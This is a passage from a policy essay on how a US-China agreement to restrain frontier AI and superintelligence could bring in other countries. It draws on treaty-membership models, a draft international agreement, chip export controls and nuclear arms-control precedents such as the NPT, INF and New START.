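| New biological weapons made with AI | Whether any capable model reaches a malicious user | Delays it |
| Loss of control of superintelligence | Whether anybody builds it | Delays it |

The treaty's drafters think humanity could probably survive most of these but not the last one, so they conclude that a halt has to cover every country. Barnett agrees that dangerous AI built in any jurisdiction would threaten the whole world.

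Suppose that five countries will eventually build a dangerous system and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The total risk is about 41 percent. If two of them stop for good, it falls to about 27 percent. If only those two could build it, their agreement would lower the risk from 19 percent to zero. Restraint by the leading two therefore removes a much smaller share of the risk when three others can also build the system, unless the delay gives everybody time to make the technology safer.

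Weakest-link dangers also change an outsider's reasons for staying out. In the example with twenty small states, a state that refuses to join still enjoys nearly all the benefits of the two powers' restraint. But if its own program could cause the disaster, it would risk losing those benefits by going ahead, so a government that believed in the danger would have good reason to hold back without being asked. The governments most likely to spoil the agreement are those that doubt the danger or want the technology badly enough to accept the risk.

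Gan's simulations show how dangerous it can be when one competitor keeps racing. In them, a leader slows down while a follower six months behind races on, and the follower's safety research is half as productive. Two powers that slowed together would be in a similar position to the leader if a third country kept racing, although any third country is now further behind.

| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe from the leader | Risk from the follower | Total |
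|---|---|---|---|
| Races, with half of its computing power for research | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Slows down, with 2.5% for research | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| Slows further, with 0.85% for research | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Pauses for 12 months for safety research, then races | 19% | 10% | 29% |

The deepest slowdown isn't the safest. It makes the leader's own program less dangerous, but it also gives the follower, whose safety research is weaker, more time close to the frontier. A complete pause with an end date is safer than either slowdown, partly because the leader moves its research computing power into safety during the pause, and partly because it later gets through the dangerous stage quickly. The probabilities come from a scenario in which an ordinary race has a very high chance of catastrophe, so only the pattern is informative.

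If the leader can't end the danger from the follower's program by reaching the most advanced AI first, the risk after the 12-month pause is 94 percent instead of 29 percent. It falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. Free-riding on safety research would therefore reduce the risk. Two powers that paused could share their safety findings, even with countries that refused to join them, provided that the findings didn't also help those countries build more capable systems.

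### Whether the chance for a two-power agreement is disappearing

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. At present, the US and China could agree on restraints and each bring in its allies. That would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, because there would be more governments to satisfy, or if fewer states aligned with either power.

He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose this ability and sorts them by how easily they could undo the change.

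| How hard the change is to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, the creation or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spreading beyond governments' ability to track them, AI development or political power spreading to more states |
| Reversible | States refusing inspections, governments being unwilling to enforce the rules |

If this classification is right, waiting is risky. Washington and Beijing might become willing to accept inspections or enforcement after a crisis, but by then more countries might have chips and know how to train frontier models, so an agreement between the two might no longer be sufficient.

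The evidence on whether this is already happening is mixed. The American share of new computing power is rising, so AI is becoming more concentrated in relative terms. But Barnett is concerned about the absolute number of chips in smaller countries, which he says is growing rapidly. The share is the better measure for dangers that depend on total development, while the absolute number matters more for dangers that one country can cause alone, because that country needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run.

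More efficient training lowers that number. Suppose a country has only a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, a threefold improvement a year, the requirement would fall within its reach in about 4.2 years. At the fastest, sixtyfold, it would take a little over thirteen months. Buying more chips would shorten both periods. The two powers would slow this progress if they stopped their own research and kept its results secret. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

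Other barriers should last longer. Barnett considers it unlikely that anyone will soon make advanced chips without the huge factories they now require, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. The speed at which chips spread therefore depends largely on whom a few existing suppliers will sell to. He recommends fewer direct sales to small buyers and more remote access to large data centers, where authorities can see the chips and cut off a customer.

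He also concedes that nobody knows how much spreading would be too much, and that governments may recognize the limit only after passing it. This makes the argument hard to test. It is a good reason to track chips now, but it gives the two powers no deadline for agreeing.

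## Bringing other countries in without weakening the terms

If a long pause gives other countries time to catch up, the United States and China need a way to bring them in. Offering everybody the same terms is simplest, but it can leave the agreement with no depth. In the example with two powers and twenty small states, suppose every member has to deliver the same minimum restraint and one refusal cancels the treaty. No small state would accept a minimum above 3.9 units. Each power restrains itself by 10 units without any treaty, so the treaty would require nothing new of the two countries that matter most.

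The two powers could instead give members different duties, pay countries to join, deny technology to those that stay out, or use force.

### Different duties for different members

Gilligan proved that admitting a reluctant member need not loosen the limits on the others if each state can have its own limit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, similarly sets different terms for two classes of member. Five states that already had nuclear weapons may keep them. All the others promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate an end to the arms race.

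The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities under it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty has therefore combined unequal duties with nearly universal membership and demanding terms for most members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which left the treaty.

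The strongest objection is that the privileged members can neglect their half of the bargain. India refused to sign partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with the five. Their complaint has had more force since February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired.

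An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. A cap on training runs would apply to the United States and China too, and they would give up the most. But they would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, so a country hoping to catch up could still complain that the cap preserved their lead.

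A common cap is also easier for weaker countries to accept than a common minimum effort, because it doesn't constrain them until they reach it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* gives a nuclear example. The expired US-Russia treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed this number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so Beijing might accept the same limit. The agreement would then constrain the United States and Russia but have almost no depth for China, at least until China built more launchers.

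A country's view of which duties are fair depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Beijing argues that Washington and Moscow have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their nuclear arsenals first, because theirs are much larger. If China made the same argument about AI, it would expect the United States to slow down first. South Korea or France could then use the argument against both countries.

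### Paying countries to join

In the example, a small state loses 18 points by joining the two powers, which gain 39 between them. If the powers transferred between 18 and 39 points to the small state, all three would be better off. The powers could bring in a few more states this way, but each would need a larger transfer than the last, because every new member adds to the restraint that outsiders enjoy.

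| Small states in the treaty | Payment each one needs | Each power's share of the payments | What each power would lose by leaving, before payments | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 50 | 21% |
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 49.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| 3 | 22 | 33 | 45.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 24.2 | 48.3 | 42 | 37% |

With three small states in the agreement, each power pays 33 points to avoid losing 45.5. With four, each would pay 48.3 points to avoid losing 42, so it would do better to leave and let the other power carry on with the small states. The two powers can therefore pay only three countries out of twenty to join.

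Once small states have joined, one power's exit no longer ends the treaty, so a power that leaves can still benefit from what the remaining members do. The fourth column shows that its loss from leaving falls to zero when ten small states are in, even if they joined for free. A clause cancelling the treaty if either power left would formally restore the threat of collapse, but the remaining members might prefer to keep the treaty.

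Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find the same limit in a more general model. If countries differ only in how much it costs them to cut pollution, side payments can't sustain a treaty that includes both types of country and has more than two members. If they differ in how much they suffer from pollution, the worst-affected can pay others to join, and the larger the difference, the more countries they can bring in. But such a treaty can include at most two of the worst-affected countries.

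In this model, a duopoly would be worse at enlarging an agreement than a single dominant power, because each of the two countries is tempted to leave the payments to the other. A single country that suffers ten times as much damage as the rest can pay six others to join, while two such countries together can pay only two. To build a treaty of ten, a single paying country has to suffer about 16 times as much damage as the countries it pays, and a pair about 130 times as much.

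Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, are more optimistic about differences between countries. They find that a treaty including every country can be stable even without payments between them if the countries that gain most from cooperation can also provide it at the lowest cost. With payments, many other distributions of benefits and costs also work, and very uneven ones work best.

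In the example, if restraint were ten times as costly for the small state, the treaty would require only 0.21 units from it instead of 2.1, and the state would break even without being paid to join. A state with hardly any frontier development might likewise join an AI agreement without payment. The countries worth paying are the ones that could become a third player, and they have more to give up.

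It's unclear whether the United States and China fit the favorable pattern. They have the most AI development to cut, so each unit of restraint may be easier for them. But they also have the most to lose if restraint undermines their strategic position.

There is good evidence that payments attract countries to treaties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gained a fund for developing countries in 1990, and China and India joined within two years. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties offering assistance had far more ratifications.

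The main objection to paying countries to join is that a country that expects payment has a reason to hold out. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge cite a model by Hoel and Schneider in which the prospect of payment shrinks the largest stable treaty. They think this result depends heavily on how the model represents social pressure to join, but the incentive to hold out seems realistic.

AI adds a further difficulty because what governments want most in return for joining is probably chips, which they could use to break the agreement. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Renting out chips in a monitored data center is safer than handing them over, since the owner can cut off a tenant that breaks the rules.

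### Refusing to sell to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive. Its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and later banned exports to those countries. They extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators, so a country that wanted to sell refrigerators to members had to join.

In the example, a penalty of more than 18 points would bring in the first small state. The penalty has to grow as others join, because free-riding becomes more rewarding. Keeping all twenty in would take a penalty of about 72 points each, nearly half of what a lone outsider would otherwise get. A trade ban can grow this way automatically, since the outsider loses another market each time a country joins.

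Threats to restrict trade are often hard to believe because the restriction also hurts the country that imposes it. But refusing to sell chips slows the outsider's AI development even if the outsider never joins, so the members gain something from carrying out the threat.

The proposed superintelligence agreement relies heavily on this. Under its rules for chips:

- Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with tracking.
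- Machines for making AI chips would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing, even for sales between members, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.
- Sales of either to outsiders would normally be refused.
- Outsiders would also need special permission to buy ordinary processors made with any manufacturing process from the last fifteen years or so.

The last rule is probably the strongest incentive in the draft, because it threatens access to almost every kind of modern electronics. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, although the drafters suggest that members could end this too.

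Denial works only while the two powers and their suppliers act together. During the Cold War, Western countries similarly restricted sales of sensitive technology to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company nevertheless sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure could manage a few states that refuse to have their AI chips tracked, but that tracking could become impossible if such states acquired enough hardware.

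The United States and China would enforce a joint agreement mainly through chip controls, but Washington currently uses those controls against China. China also makes AI chips. If both countries stopped selling chips to outsiders, each would be tempted to make an exception for a friendly government, and the other would have to decide whether to do the same.

Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes nearly all the leading chips, but Beijing doesn't recognize it as a state that can sign treaties. The drafters suggest handling this the way nuclear agreements do. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States. This has worked for decades, but nuclear safeguards never gave Beijing a say over Taiwan's most important industry.

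### Who would run the draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in California, published the draft in November 2025. Barnett is one of them, so his warnings aren't independent of the draft. They intend it as an illustration that governments could develop, and they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

The agreement would be open to every country, but an Executive Council would govern it, and at first the council would have only two members, the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The unequal rights of the members come from a few rules:

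| Subject | Rights of the United States and China | Rights of other members |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | Both must agree, and this is enough to bind everybody | They can make recommendations |
| Surprise inspections | Both must agree, so each can block an inspection of its own sites | They can request inspections but can't block them |
| Medium-sized training runs anywhere | Inspectors from both countries must give written approval | They must report the runs in advance |
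| Information collected by the technical body | Both receive all of it | They receive what the technical body chooses to share |

A medium-sized training run starts at 10²² calculations, which 16 H100s could do in about a week. A French university that wanted to train such a model would need permission from the US and Chinese governments.

The drafters defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power over AI lies, and they want few vetoes so that the rules can change quickly. Speed does matter. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year despite the ban on research, a training cap left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that would have needed 27 times the permitted computing power at the start.

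The blocking right on inspections is harder to defend. Other countries would have to trust that the United States and China were complying, even when an inspection that could settle their doubts had been blocked. The two powers have an interest in watching each other, but this wouldn't help other countries if both cheated.

The drafters expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits, and by sanctioning some that refuse. They offer no model or estimate for this. They concede that countries such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it served their interests, and they leave open which of them might get a seat on the agreement's council.

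### Using force

If a state can't be persuaded, the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anybody who is building superintelligence or is about to. A member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would come first. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the country using force would have to state its purpose publicly, stop when the threat ended and take no territory.

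A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to force after leaving. In principle these rules apply to the United States and China too, although it's hard to see who would make either of them comply.

The drafters list precedents, including the cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments are willing to use force against a dangerous program, and the drafters claim no more than that for them. The consequences are less encouraging. In November 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and the war had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, as The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'* reports.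 The drafters also cite the sanctions on North Korea after its withdrawal, but North Korea kept its weapons.

The most serious risk of using force is escalation. Several of the countries best placed to become a third player have nuclear weapons, like France, or an American promise of protection, like Japan and South Korea. A Chinese strike on a South Korean data center could draw the US and China into the war that their agreement was supposed to make less likely. Threats of force are more credible against weak countries, but those countries are less likely to build superintelligence.

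The safeguards against abuse also depend on the two powers. The Executive Council would review each use of force, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had attacked without good reason. Beijing might also use a rule that permits attacks on chip sites to justify pressure on Taiwan, whatever the draft says about territory.

### A treaty that a third country outgrew

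The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what can happen when a third country stays outside an agreement. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. China wasn't a party and built up a large force of such missiles.

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and its NATO allies supported the accusation, so it had a reason to leave that didn't involve China. But Trump also named China when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave. The day after the withdrawal took effect, his defense secretary said he wanted to place new intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

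China was therefore one cause of the American decision, though probably not sufficient by itself. Russia's violation gave the United States the right to leave the treaty, and China's missiles made leaving more attractive than trying to save it. Still, the treaty survived three decades with China outside it. An AI agreement might have much less time, because a country can acquire chips faster than it can build a missile force.

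### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2020 the Trump administration demanded that China join the talks about the treaty's future. *Трамп выступил за переговоры России, Китая и США по вооружениям*, in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that Washington wanted three-way talks, China preferred to include Britain and France, and Russia considered only two-way talks realistic.

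Washington eventually stopped insisting that China join, and in 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired in February 2026 regardless of the demand to include China. But that demand has made a replacement harder to negotiate, because American officials want China in the new agreement and China refuses.

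The demand has some basis. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and an American government that has to deter two rivals at once has reason to care about both arsenals. But China now has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* (Kang). Washington has also known since 2019 that Beijing would refuse, so a government that wanted to avoid limits could make the same demand for that reason.

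The demand is an obstacle whether or not it is sincere. It also shows that a third country can weaken a bargain between two others without catching up to them. China has about an eighth as many warheads as the United States or Russia, and this has been enough to make the United States unwilling to negotiate a new limit without China.

### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump raised three-way arms control again during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. A senior American official had said beforehand that Washington didn't expect an agreement, as Khaama Press' *Trump to Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts With Putin and Xi* (2026) reports.

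The meeting produced a joint declaration on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. The presidents repeated a 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no talks on limiting nuclear weapons. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

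Officials had reportedly explored an understanding on AI in nuclear command systems before the meeting, but the declaration didn't include one. Xi proposed regular meetings and a crisis communication channel among the three countries, and called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons. Beijing still rejects three-way disarmament talks, which its foreign ministry spokesman has called "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China instead proposes that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

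All of these proposals are broad and shallow. A promise not to strike first doesn't limit any country's arsenal, and a call to abolish all weapons doesn't commit any country until every country agrees.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a more practical option, which is for the three countries to warn each other before missile launches. The United States and Russia already do this, as do China and Russia. China also voluntarily warned Washington before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a similar measure. Such measures require little of the countries involved, so a third country can join without anyone having to weaken the terms.

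Adding one country can also create pressure to add others. Washington wants China to join the nuclear talks. Russian officials have in the past wanted Britain and France to join too, but those two countries are reluctant because their arsenals are smaller. The same could happen with AI if the United States asked for limits on France, and China then asked for limits on Japan and South Korea.

### What the lesser AI powers want

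The Shenzhen meeting alarmed governments that weren't invited. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference where the victors of the Second World War settled much of Europe's future. He was talking about Ukraine, but the same complaint would apply to an AI agreement that Washington and Beijing wrote for everybody.

In January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together or let stronger countries decide for them. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

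Lesser powers have also supported forums where every country has a voice. About sixty governments, including France, India and China, signed a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a yearly dialogue on AI governance for all its members. A month later, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI.

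These statements are mostly about having a say. They don't show that a government would break a safety agreement because it had no part in writing it, and a country that feared superintelligence might be relieved that others had stopped its development. But a government that wanted to stay out of the agreement could use its exclusion from the drafting as a justification.

A coalition of lesser powers would achieve little through its own restraint. In the example, the largest stable coalition among the small states alone has three members and adds 0.6 units to the 40 that the two powers provide. Its influence would come from what its members control. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together refused to enforce chip rules they had no part in making, the two powers would find those rules very hard to enforce.

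The draft superintelligence agreement lets the Executive Council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", but each new seat would come with a veto. Suppose each council member is 80 percent likely to support a necessary tightening of the cap, independently of the others. A council of two would pass it 64 percent of the time, and a council of six only 26 percent. The cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a blocked decision would usually make the agreement shallower.

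The council could also invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. Carney and Merz could then take part, but only Washington and Beijing would decide, which would keep decisions fast.
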